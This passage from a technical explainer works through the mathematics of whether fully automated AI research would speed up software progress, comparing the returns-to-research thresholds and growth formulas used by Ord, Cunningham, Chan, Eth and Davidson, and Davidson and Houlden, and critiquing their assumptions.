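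Cunningham and colleagues use the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. This is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay fixed. It includes every route by which A affects dA/dt.

With φ = 1 − β, Jones's law is dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ. When the AI workforce L is proportional to A, the exponents of A add up to φ + λ.

All four conditions come from λ > β. Adding 1 − β to both sides gives 1 + λ − β > 1, which is Ord's condition. Substituting φ = 1 − β then gives φ + λ > 1.

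| Where the form appears | Quantity that must exceed 1 | What it measures | Value if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson; Chan and colleagues | r = λ/β | Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input | 1.5 |
| Ord | r = 1 + λ − β | The power of A to which dA/dt is proportional | 1.25 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A | Percentage rise in dA/dt when A rises by 1% | 1.25 |
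| Jones's law with φ = 1 − β | φ + λ | The same power of A, split into two parts | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 |

With constant exponents, the last three quantities are the same number. The ratio is a different number that passes 1 at the same moment, when λ equals β.

This agreement does not hold if β is negative. With λ = 0.75 and β = −0.5, the growth exponent is 2.25 and progress accelerates, but λ/β is −1.5, which appears to be below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore restrict their ratio form to positive β, where progress with fixed labour would slow down.

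Several other letters change meaning between papers. Chan and colleagues use E for research labour, and Cunningham and colleagues use it for the computing power used in experiments. C stands for computing power in Ord's paper and AI capabilities in theirs. The constant k stands for a workforce in one paper and sets the speed of growth in another.

### How far apart the ratio and the exponent are

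Since λ − β equals β × (λ/β − 1), a short formula connects the two meanings of r:

growth exponent − 1 = β × (r − 1)

The growth exponent's distance from 1 is β times the ratio's distance from 1. With β = 0.5, for example, a ratio of 1.5 gives an exponent of 1.25. If β is 1, the exponent equals the ratio.

The two definitions give almost the same value for the averages that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio is 1.40/1.01, or 1.39, and the exponent is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, also 1.39. Someone who confused the definitions would get the right answer here and might not notice the mistake until they used different estimates.

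The gap is much wider in other cases. For chip density and the US economy, the exponents in the table describe what would happen if research input grew in proportion to A.

| Case | λ | β | Ratio λ/β | Growth exponent | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 57% as long |
| Eth and Davidson's fast example | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 63% as long |
| Chan and colleagues' averages | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% as long |
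| Eth and Davidson's slow example | 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% as long |
| US economy | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 4 times as long |

The two scales also have different limits. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 and β to be positive, so his exponent stays below 2, whereas the ratio can be arbitrarily large if β is small enough. The exponent can also be negative, which the ratio can't. A ratio of zero would mean that more research brought no gain, but with an exponent of zero, software efficiency still rises by the same number of units every month, though this is slow in proportional terms. With λ = 1, the exponent is zero when the ratio is 0.5.

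A higher ratio λ/β doesn't guarantee a sharper acceleration, because the size of the speed-up depends on λ − β, which is the growth exponent minus 1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15, the ratio is 2 and each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5, but each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before.

The ratio is easier to measure because steady growth rates determine λ/β but not β itself. Published estimates are therefore often ratios, but drawing a growth curve requires the exponent.

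### Adding up the feedback paths

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. Each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum of the strengths of all paths from A to dA/dt.

The simplest model of full automation has two paths. One goes directly from A to dA/dt and has an elasticity of 1 − β, which reflects how past progress changes the difficulty of further progress for a given workforce. The other goes through AI labour. A 1% rise in A enlarges the AI workforce by 1%, and a 1% larger workforce raises dA/dt by λ%, so the path's strength is 1 × λ. The sum is

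total elasticity = (1 − β) + (1 × λ)

Suppose again that λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, and that A rises by 1%. This raises dA/dt by 0.5% through the direct path and 0.75% through AI labour, or about 1.25% in total. The growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, therefore rises by about 0.25%. The threshold for the total is 1 because dA/dt and A then rise by the same percentage, so the growth rate does not change.

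Changing one link changes only one factor. If a 1% rise in A increased the AI workforce by only 0.8%, the path through labour would have a strength of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the total would be 1.1.

Cunningham and colleagues put AI capabilities between software efficiency and research, so their path has two elasticities, one from efficiency to capabilities and one from capabilities to dA/dt. Both depend on the unit used for capabilities, and there is no agreed unit. Replacing a capability score with its square would double the first elasticity and halve the second. Their product would stay the same, so the condition doesn't depend on the choice of score.

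The sum also leads back to the ratio. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides of the condition and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × (elasticity of research input with respect to A) > 1

The condition is r > 1 only when the AI workforce is proportional to A, because the second factor is then 1.

Adding up paths works only when software efficiency is the only stock. If revenue from better AI also buys more chips, the stock of chips grows too, and each stock speeds up the other's growth. For such cases, Cunningham and colleagues use a result from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models several kinds of research together with the economy that pays for them. The result uses a grid of elasticities, which measure how strongly each stock affects additions to itself and to every other stock. Growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue,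 a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. With only one stock, the grid has a single entry, the total elasticity.

### A condition for one moment

The ratio and the growth exponent describe a whole growth path only if λ and β stay constant and the AI workforce stays proportional to A. The total elasticity needs neither assumption because it is a slope at one point. It indicates whether the growth rate is rising or falling at the present level of software efficiency, even if that changes later. Cunningham and colleagues also think researchers might be able to measure it without knowing the full formula for how people, AI systems and computing power combine to produce research.

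When people still do part of the research, the total elasticity changes with the share done by AI. In Whitfill and Wu's model of a mixed workforce, the path through AI labour has a strength of λ times that share. With λ fixed at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8 when AI does 40% of the research, and progress slows. When AI does 80%, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

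The total can also fall. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs computing for two essential processes, only one of which AI researchers can improve. At first, the improvable process uses nearly all the computing, so improving it helps almost as much as improving both. As it becomes more efficient, the other process takes a growing share of the computing. With the same λ and β, and an AI workforce proportional to overall efficiency, acceleration ends once the unimproved process takes one seventh of the computing. At that point the direct path contributes 0.5 and the path through AI labour contributes 0.64, but 0.14 is subtracted because each further gain in one process does less for overall efficiency, so the total is 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

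A total elasticity above 1 today is therefore weaker evidence than a ratio above 1 that is known to be constant. But nobody knows that the ratio is constant, so the data can often support only the claim about today's elasticity.

### Where the notations mislead

The most likely error is to take a ratio of 1.5 from one paper and use it as the exponent in Ord's equation. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the growth rate after ten doublings of software efficiency is about 5.7 times its starting value. With an exponent of 1.5, it would be 32 times. When λ is at most 1, this mistake exaggerates the acceleration for any ratio above 1. At a ratio of 1.5, the correct exponent is 1 + λ/3, which is then at most 1.33.

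Mistakes about φ can put a field on the wrong side of the threshold. With a fixed staff, a φ above 0 means only that each month adds more units of efficiency than the last. The proportional growth rate rises only if φ is above 1.

With an AI workforce, φ only has to be above 1 − λ. If λ is 1, that means φ above 0, so a paper that leaves out duplicated work can correctly give φ > 0 as the condition for an explosion. The rule fails if one carries it over to human researchers, or to AI researchers who duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, φ has to be above 0.25, and a field with φ = 0.1 slows down even under full automation. (The condition on φ changes again when experiments need computing power.)

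Readers can also mistake the elasticity along one path for the total. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is well below 1 when labour is constant, which is evidence about the direct path only. For chip density, Jones's β of 0.2 gives a direct elasticity of 0.8, so proportional progress would keep slowing if staff numbers stayed constant. If the workforce instead grew in proportion to chip density and λ were 1, the total elasticity would be 1.8 and proportional progress would accelerate.

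While people still do much of the work, r alone does not determine whether the threshold is met. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1 in their calibration, but still place AI research below the threshold because improvements in AI don't yet add enough to research effort.

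## Growth above, at and below the threshold

With an AI workforce on fixed hardware, software efficiency A rises at the rate dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β). Solving this equation gives the level of efficiency at each date.

Let m stand for the acceleration exponent λ − β, A₀ for software efficiency on the day of full automation, and g₀ for its growth rate on that day. Moving everything that contains A to one side gives

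A^(−1−m) × dA = c × dt

Adding up both sides from the starting day to time t gives

(A₀^(−m) − A^(−m)) / m = c × t

Since g₀ equals c × A₀^m, this rearranges to

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − m × g₀ × t)^(−1/m)

If m is 0, the formula can't be used because it divides by zero. The solution is then ordinary exponential growth, A₀ × e^(g₀t).

The formula is easier to interpret through the current doubling time, which is how long software efficiency would take to double if it kept growing at its present rate. The growth rate at time t is g₀ / (1 − m × g₀ × t), and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. Therefore

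doubling time at t = starting doubling time − 0.693 × m × t

The doubling time changes linearly. It shortens by about 0.2 months each month if m is 0.3, stays constant if m is 0, and lengthens by about 0.2 months each month if m is −0.3.

### The three curves

Above the threshold, m is positive, and a doubling time that falls in a straight line must reach zero. It does so at the time

t* = 1 / (m × g₀)

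and software efficiency in the model then becomes infinite. In the earlier example with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, m is 0.3 and the first doubling takes six months. However many doublings one adds up, the total never passes 32 months. The first ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 28 months, and all the infinitely many others fit into the last four.

Most of the acceleration comes late. Whatever the value of m, the growth rate has only doubled halfway to t*. It reaches ten times its starting value after 90% of the time and a hundred times after 99%. Doubling the starting growth rate halves the time to t*, so a developer with more chips would get there sooner. Chan and colleagues say growth cannot actually become infinite, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

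At the threshold, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. This growth can still be very fast by ordinary standards. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the current time for better software alone to double the efficiency of training AI systems. If full automation maintained that pace and the workforce grew in proportion, there would be 100 times as many automated researchers after about 30 months. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by the same factor.

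Below the threshold, m is negative, and software efficiency grows roughly as a power of time. It eventually grows as the square of time if m is −0.5, in a straight line if m is −1, and as the square root of time if m is −2 (as when λ = 1 and β = 3, Jones's figure for the US economy). The growth rate eventually halves each time the period since full automation doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues label this case "fizzling out". The label describes the growth rate, since efficiency itself keeps rising and eventually passes any level, though this can take a very long time. If m is −0.5 and the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, the first thousandfold gain takes 34 years and the next takes more than a thousand years. As Ord points out, diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in models of this kind, but that is only because the models assume a simple power law, and progress in a real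 field could stop altogether.

### Close to the threshold

The three formulas give widely different growth in the very long run, but for the first few years, a field just above the threshold grows much like one just below it.

The table compares five values of r, assuming that β is 1 and that the doubling time starts at 4.5 months. With β at 1, r equals λ and m equals r − 1. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings.

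| r | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Time for a millionfold gain | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 times | 830 times | 30 months | 16 times the starting rate |
| 1.05 | 7.0 times | 60 times | 65 months | Twice the starting rate |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 40 times | 90 months | The starting rate |
| 0.95 | 5.9 times | 30 times | 130 months | Half the starting rate |
| 0.8 | 4.8 times | 16 times | 487 months | One sixteenth of the starting rate |

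(The rows above the threshold have a λ above 1. Setting λ to 1 and varying β instead changes the times for r = 1.05 and r = 0.95 by less than three months.)

By the time software is a million times as efficient, progress is still less than twice as fast as at the start if r = 1.05, and half as fast if r = 0.95. After a year, software has improved 7.0-fold in the first case and 5.9-fold in the second, a difference that only very good data could reveal. But at r = 1.05 the model predicts infinite efficiency after 130 months, while at r = 0.95 software has by then only just become a million times as efficient.

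Ord gives an example with two exponents even closer to the threshold. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.001, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time. If it is proportional to A^0.999, efficiency eventually grows as the thousandth power of time but always stays finite. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, however, efficiency in the first case would take about 540 years to reach infinity.

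He concludes that when measurements put a field near the threshold, its future behaviour will be extremely hard to determine, because it is so sensitive to small differences and the measurements are rough. This is right about the long run, but such errors matter less over the next two or three years. A forecaster who mistakes an r of 1.05 for 0.95 gets the curve's eventual shape completely wrong, but the gain after two years wrong by only a factor of two. The starting growth rate, which doesn't affect the threshold, matters more over such a period. If the doubling time started at nine months instead of 4.5, the gain after two years at r = 1 would be about 6-fold instead of 40-fold.

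Whether r = 1.05 would count as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. If capabilities rise in proportion to software efficiency, any constant r above 1 satisfies that definition, however long it takes. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. At r = 1.05, progress would take almost ten years to become ten times as fast, and by then software would have to be 10^20 times as efficient as at the start. Software efficiency would very probably reach some limit first, so a field this close to the threshold might never accelerate enough for anyone to call it an explosion.

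### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Progress becomes ten times as fast once software efficiency has grown by a factor of 10^(1/m), so the required gain falls steeply as m rises. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, m is 0.39 and each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%. Progress is then ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when software is about 370 times as efficient.

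To turn this into a date, they set the first doubling at 4.5 months and add up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The closed formula gives the same answer and puts t*, the time at which the pace becomes infinite, at about 19 months. That is only two months after the pace reaches tenfold, so the last part of the curve is the least reliable.

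The calculation starts from today's pace of software progress, which human researchers and their present AI tools produce, and leaves out any initial jump in research input. Replacing them with a much larger AI workforce would speed up progress from the first day and make every later date earlier.

Other simplifications could make the real path slower. Chan and colleagues assume that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck emerges. Their figures for the returns to research, like Eth and Davidson's, may also partly reflect growing computing power. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they use little. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to better software will therefore overstate r for a fixed stock of chips. The 4.5-month figure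 may have the same problem, since it describes the same kind of progress over a similar period, so the first doubling could take longer if the stock of chips doesn't grow.

The λ of 1.40 is inconsistent with duplicated work. It also shortens the time, because the pace of acceleration depends on λ − β. The following times are for lower values of λ, with r still at 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

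| λ | β | λ − β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 44 months |

All three rows are equally far above the threshold when measured by r, but the last takes more than two and a half times as long as the first. The second row applies when there is no duplication, and any duplication raises the time above 23 months. An r of 1.39 therefore does not support the figure of 17 months without a value for λ.

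### When the stock of chips grows

In reality, the stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means that it doubles every seven months. More chips run more AI researchers, so the workforce becomes proportional to the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency. Ord writes the equation with the stock of chips, C, included:

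dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

At r = 1, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is δ × C^λ. This rate doesn't depend on how good the software already is, but it rises with C. If C grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of A, which means A grows doubly exponentially. For example, if λ = 1 and chips double every seven months, the growth rate of A also doubles every seven months.

Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the millionfold gain that took 90 months on fixed hardware now takes about 23. Duplication weakens the effect. If λ and β are both 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many chips, and the same gain takes about 34 months. Doubly exponential growth is faster than any exponential, but Ord classes it as a kind of growth that never reaches infinity in finite time. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but stays above zero.

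Cunningham and colleagues call the case of r = 1 a "knife-edge", because any deviation in r tips growth to one side or the other. Growing hardware tips it too, even with r fixed, and any steady rate of growth in chips is enough. If r is slightly above 1, growing hardware brings the infinity much closer. In the example with r = 1.05, chips that double every seven months bring t* forward from 130 months to about 26. (Below the threshold, growing hardware keeps software progress from fading to nothing.)

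None of this would be a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because software alone would not cause it. The acceleration at r = 1 also depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow at the same percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect that limits on power, capital or general economic growth may slow the supply of chips. If the stock stopped growing after two years, software progress at r = 1 would stop accelerating but continue at the pace it had reached, nearly eleven times the starting pace.

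### When r falls below 1

On fixed hardware, r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears the limit of what the chips can do, though Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible first. Progress therefore speeds up while r is above 1, is fastest when r crosses 1, and slows down afterwards. In this model, an explosion is the time a field spends above the threshold. How dramatic it gets depends on how long that time lasts and how high r is when it begins.

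For example, suppose λ is 1, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, and r starts at 1.4 but falls by 0.05 with each doubling of software efficiency. If r stayed at 1.4, the model's software efficiency would become infinite after 23 months. With r falling, progress accelerates for eight doublings and peaks after about 20 months at only 2.7 times its starting pace. After fifteen doublings, a little over three years from the start, the pace is roughly back where it began, and software is about 33,000 times as efficient. If r falls by only 0.02 per doubling, it stays above the threshold for twenty doublings, and the pace peaks at about ten times its starting value.

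A steady decline of this kind resembles the rule that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulations. Other rules give quite different curves. Ord suggests adding a braking term to the growth equation that is negligible at first and dominates near the ceiling, much as crowding limits an animal population. With the λ and β of the 17-month calculation and his simplest braking term, progress would keep accelerating until software reached about a third of its maximum efficiency, with fewer than two doublings left, and then slow down. Under the steady decline, half or more of the possible doublings can still remain when progress is fastest. The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, and an r measured today would be the same in both cases.

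The ceiling may also be lower than the limit set by physics. Ord lists several other limits that software could reach first. For instance, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible software for the same chips, and the available training data may lack what an AI system needs to learn certain skills. A field could therefore drop below the threshold, find a new approach and rise above it again. It would then have several short accelerations instead of one long one.

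Estimates of the distance to the ceiling are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden based theirs partly on interviews in which people suggested how software might become more efficient than the human brain and guessed the size of the gains. When readers later questioned the result online, one of the two agreed that the range should be much wider than the one in their simulations, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range also puts more probability on a ceiling close to today's software, in which case even a high r would bring only a brief acceleration.

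## How large the speed-up is below the threshold

When r is below 1, the pace of progress can still jump on the day of full automation if the chips run far more AI researchers than the human staff they replace, but it then slows. How much software improves before the pace returns to normal depends on the size of the jump and how close r is to 1.

### The jump and the fade

Let g_old be the growth rate of software efficiency just before full automation, and suppose that automation multiplies research input by J. Software efficiency is still A₀ on that day, so only L changes in Jones's law, and growth jumps to J^λ × g_old. After that, the growth rate depends on A in the same way as before:

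growth rate of A = J^λ × g_old × (A/A₀)^(λ−β)

Below the threshold, growth slows as A rises, and it is back at g_old when (A/A₀)^(β−λ) has grown as large as J^λ. Raising both to the power 1/(β−λ) gives an exponent of λ/(β−λ), which equals r/(1−r). The gain in software efficiency by that time is therefore

A/A₀ = J^(r/(1−r))

The exponent r/(1−r) is 1 when r is 0.5, 4 when r is 0.8, and 9 when r is 0.9. A tenfold increase in research input therefore produces a tenfold gain when r is 0.5 and a billionfold gain when r is 0.9.

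The time this takes follows from the doubling time, which lengthens by 0.693 × (β − λ) months every month. It starts at the old doubling time divided by J^λ and has to climb all the way back. Since the old doubling time is 0.693/g_old, the climb takes

time = (1 − J^(−λ)) / ((β − λ) × g_old)

Suppose that J is 10, β is 1 and software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months before automation. If r is 0.8, growth jumps to 6.3 times its old rate, and the first doubling takes about three weeks. Growth falls to half that new rate after five months and returns to its old rate after about 27 months, by which time software is 10,000 times as efficient. At the old rate, it would have become about 67 times as efficient over the same period.

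If r is 0.5, the growth rate jumps only 3.2-fold and returns to its old level after about nine months. By then, software has improved tenfold, compared with about fourfold at the old rate. The table includes two more values of r. All its figures are calculated from assumed values and are not published estimates.

| r | Initial speed-up | Time until the old pace returns | Gain by then | Gain at the old pace | Gain with a fixed human staff |
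|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 9 months | 10-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 27 months | 10,000-fold | 67-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | 57 months | 1 billion-fold | 6,300-fold | 9.7-fold |

Outcomes below the threshold vary widely with r. At r = 0.25, full automation would be hard to notice in the record of software progress. At r = 0.8, the first year would bring a 400-fold gain, more than three years of software progress at the old pace. A field at r = 0.9 would probably reach the limits of its hardware before the speed-up faded.

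A larger jump increases the gain far more than it prolongs the speed-up. Chan and colleagues' estimates of the human and AI workforces would make J about 1,000. At r = 0.5, raising J from 10 to 1,000 raises the gain from tenfold to a thousandfold but extends the speed-up only from nine months to just under 13. No jump, however large, could extend it beyond 13 months. Even if the doubling time started at zero, it would lengthen by about 0.35 months every month and reach 4.5 months by then. (Both cases assume that λ stays the same however many AI researchers work at once.)

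Duplication has the opposite effect. It prolongs the speed-up but leaves the gain unchanged. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is still 0.8 and a tenfold jump still produces a 10,000-fold gain, but growth starts at only 2.5 times its old rate and the gain takes 39 months.

### What the old pace rested on

The old pace is a generous standard of comparison because, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, human researchers achieved it with ever more staff and computing power. If these inputs stopped growing, human progress would slow too. In that case, shown in the last column of the table, a fixed human staff would have made software about five times as efficient after 27 months, rather than 67 times.

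The assumptions in the two examples are also a little hard to reconcile. To keep software doubling every 4.5 months, research input would have to double every 3.6 months at r = 0.8, and every 2.25 months at r = 0.5. Companies can't hire people that fast for long. If r on fixed hardware is that low, either much of today's pace must come from growing computing power, or the pace was going to slow anyway.

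If the old pace could have continued forever, it would overtake the automated path after about 26 months at r = 0.5 and about eight years at r = 0.8. This would not show that automation had slowed research, because the old pace relies on ever more human researchers and computing power, while the automated path uses AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. A human staff of fixed size would never catch up with the automated path.

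### The lasting effect when hardware grows

Below the threshold, if the stock of chips keeps growing, software growth settles at a steady rate that is permanently higher than it would be without the feedback loop.

When the stock of chips C grows at the rate g_C, the growth rate of A is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β). This stays constant when the push from new chips, λ × g_C, exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas, (β − λ) × g_A. Hence

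g_A = λ × g_C / (β − λ) = r × g_C / (1 − r)

For comparison, a developer could keep its first fully automated system as its research staff and never upgrade it. New chips would still let it run more copies of that system, but better software would not. Research input would grow at g_C, and software efficiency at r × g_C. Upgrading the researchers therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1−r).

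Adding up the rounds of the loop gives the same multiplier. Chips that grow 1% faster make software grow r% faster. The workforce then grows a further r% faster, which adds r²% to software growth, and so on. The total is r × (1 + r + r² + …), and for any r below 1 the sum in brackets is 1/(1−r). At r = 1 each round adds as much as the one before, so the sum has no limit and growth never settles at a steady rate.

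The next table applies this to chips that double every seven months, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite. The table is also derived from Jones's law and does not allow for a ceiling on software.

| r | Eventual software doubling time without the feedback | With the feedback | Multiplier 1/(1−r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28 months | 21 months | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 7 months | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.75 months | 1.75 months | 5 |
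| 0.9 | 7.8 months | 0.8 months | 10 |

At r = 0.5, the feedback doubles the long-run growth rate, but software ends up doubling every seven months, slower than the initial 4.5 months. Long-run growth is faster than that initial pace only if r is above about 0.61. A field at r = 0.5 still speeds up temporarily. When J is 10 and β is 1, growing hardware extends this speed-up from nine months to about 16. In a field at r = 0.8, the doubling time lengthens from three weeks to 1.75 months but never returns to 4.5 months. For some years, such a field may differ little in practice from one undergoing an intelligence explosion.

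The eventual rate depends heavily on the pace of chip production but not on the initial jump J, which changes only where the path starts. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would return to the fixed-hardware path and progress would fade.

The calculation also takes g_C as given, although better AI could raise it. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, higher economic output pays for more research, and this feedback loop can combine with the technological ones to overcome diminishing returns. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth in the whole economy.

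### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden combine the initial jump with a changing r and a limit on how good software can get. Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour rises 900-fold on that day, and computing power stays fixed from then on. They treat three quantities as the main uncertainties: the initial speed-up, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software. A fourth, how strongly research responds to parallel labour, affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

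| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace per doubling of parallel research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is a change in the pace of progress, so it corresponds to J^λ rather than J. A 900-fold increase in labour gives a much smaller speed-up because researchers duplicate work and experiments still need chips. In one of the estimates behind the range, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace only 2.8-fold, while thinking 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold, since faster thinking doesn't add to the duplication. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. In surveys, AI researchers estimated 10, 21 or 28 times, depending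 on the question. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the speed-up at 5 times for an AI that is superhuman only at coding and at 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher.

The middle value for r comes from several large corrections. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They raise it to about 4, because better training also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute will no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger hardware to design for, and to 1.2 because software will have used up some of its easy gains before full automation. Omitting only the factor of two for better capabilities would put the middle value below the threshold.

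To estimate the distance to the limits, they first compare AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for error, they put this gap between 100 and a million times. They then add a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for improvements on human learning, such as more and better-chosen data, or learning rules that a brain can't physically carry out. Combining the high guesses for the separate improvements gave 10^14, which they cut to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

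Each run of the simulation draws one value for each quantity at random. It divides the recent doubling time of software by the initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden take the recent doubling time to be three months, which is shorter than Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months because it counts gains in capability as additional copies. The simulation then calculates how long each further doubling takes as r falls towards zero, and finds the stretch of the run with the most progress.

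The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software supplied half of that progress and more computing power the other half. Without new chips, making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress in that year. For scale, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

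In about 60% of runs, software alone compresses at least three years of progress into one year or less, and in about 20% it compresses at least ten. It compresses at least three years into four months or less in about 40% of runs, and at least ten years in about 10%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

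### What happens in the runs below the threshold

About 42% of the draws for r are below 1, given the shape of the range. The remaining 58% are a different set of runs from the roughly 60% that compress three years of progress into one, because over a single year the initial speed-up can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden show a sample run with r = 0.6, in which progress slows down from the start. With middle values for the other inputs, their rule gives a first doubling time of about 11 days. The second doubling takes about 15% longer, and this percentage rises slightly with each doubling as r falls. Software doubles about 12 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. That is three years of software progress, or a year and a half of overall progress. Progress returns to its old pace a little over a year after full automation.

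A run that starts below the threshold can also pass the three-year mark. A run with r = 0.9 and an initial speed-up of 32 passes it comfortably, while a run with r = 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 2 achieves little more than one year of overall progress in its first year. The first run stays far ahead over the period most people would plan for, even though it is slowing down and the second is speeding up.

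Runs above the threshold are more likely to produce the largest total progress. Ten years of progress can fit into one only if software's limits are far enough away and returns stay high until software gets close to them. Davidson and Houlden think it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold.

### Is the assumed jump too large?

In this model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the time the whole explosion takes, so the range from 2 to 32 alone changes that time by a factor of 16.

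AI systems will probably speed up research well before they can do all of it. By the time they can, they will have found many of the easy improvements, so full automation will add less than a comparison with today's human staff suggests. Davidson and Houlden accept this and say their estimates of the speed-up may be too high. They chose a middle value of 8, below all three survey figures, partly to be cautious.

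They also ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. It gave a more dramatic explosion, with about 30% of runs compressing ten years of progress into one. This is a weak reply to the objection, because they also raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the limits three years further away. They made these changes because the original values already allowed for progress made before full automation, which the new version simulates directly. But they think the higher values presumably made the explosion more dramatic, and one of the two later confirmed online that the gradual version is slower if the values stay the same.

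A more serious difficulty is that the 900-fold workforce has to share the computing power that the human staff used for testing ideas, and AI researchers who can't test their ideas may achieve very little. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by attributing half of software progress to research labour and half to experiment compute. But under their formula, more labour always speeds up progress, no matter how scarce experiments become. If labour can replace experiments only up to a point, the speed-up has a ceiling, however many AI researchers are added.

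According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour can replace computing power vary widely, depending on whether they count all research computing or only the size of the largest experiments. The low end of the range, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour, is consistent with a fairly severe bottleneck. Someone who expects experiments to limit progress could reasonably give the low end more weight than the simulation does.

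Some readers objected online that much of the evidence consists of guesses by a handful of laboratory employees, and that the mathematics makes those guesses look firmer than they are. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that at most one significant figure of the results should be taken seriously. They also provide an online version in which others can enter their own values, though this doesn't make any particular value better supported.

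The figure of 900 is a choice, since AI systems could do all the research with ten times the labour of the human staff or with 100,000 times. Defining full automation by the lower figure would give a smaller jump and a slower start. The higher figure would give a larger jump, but a company could reach it only after software had already improved a great deal, so much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began.

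## What delays in the feedback loop do to growth above the threshold

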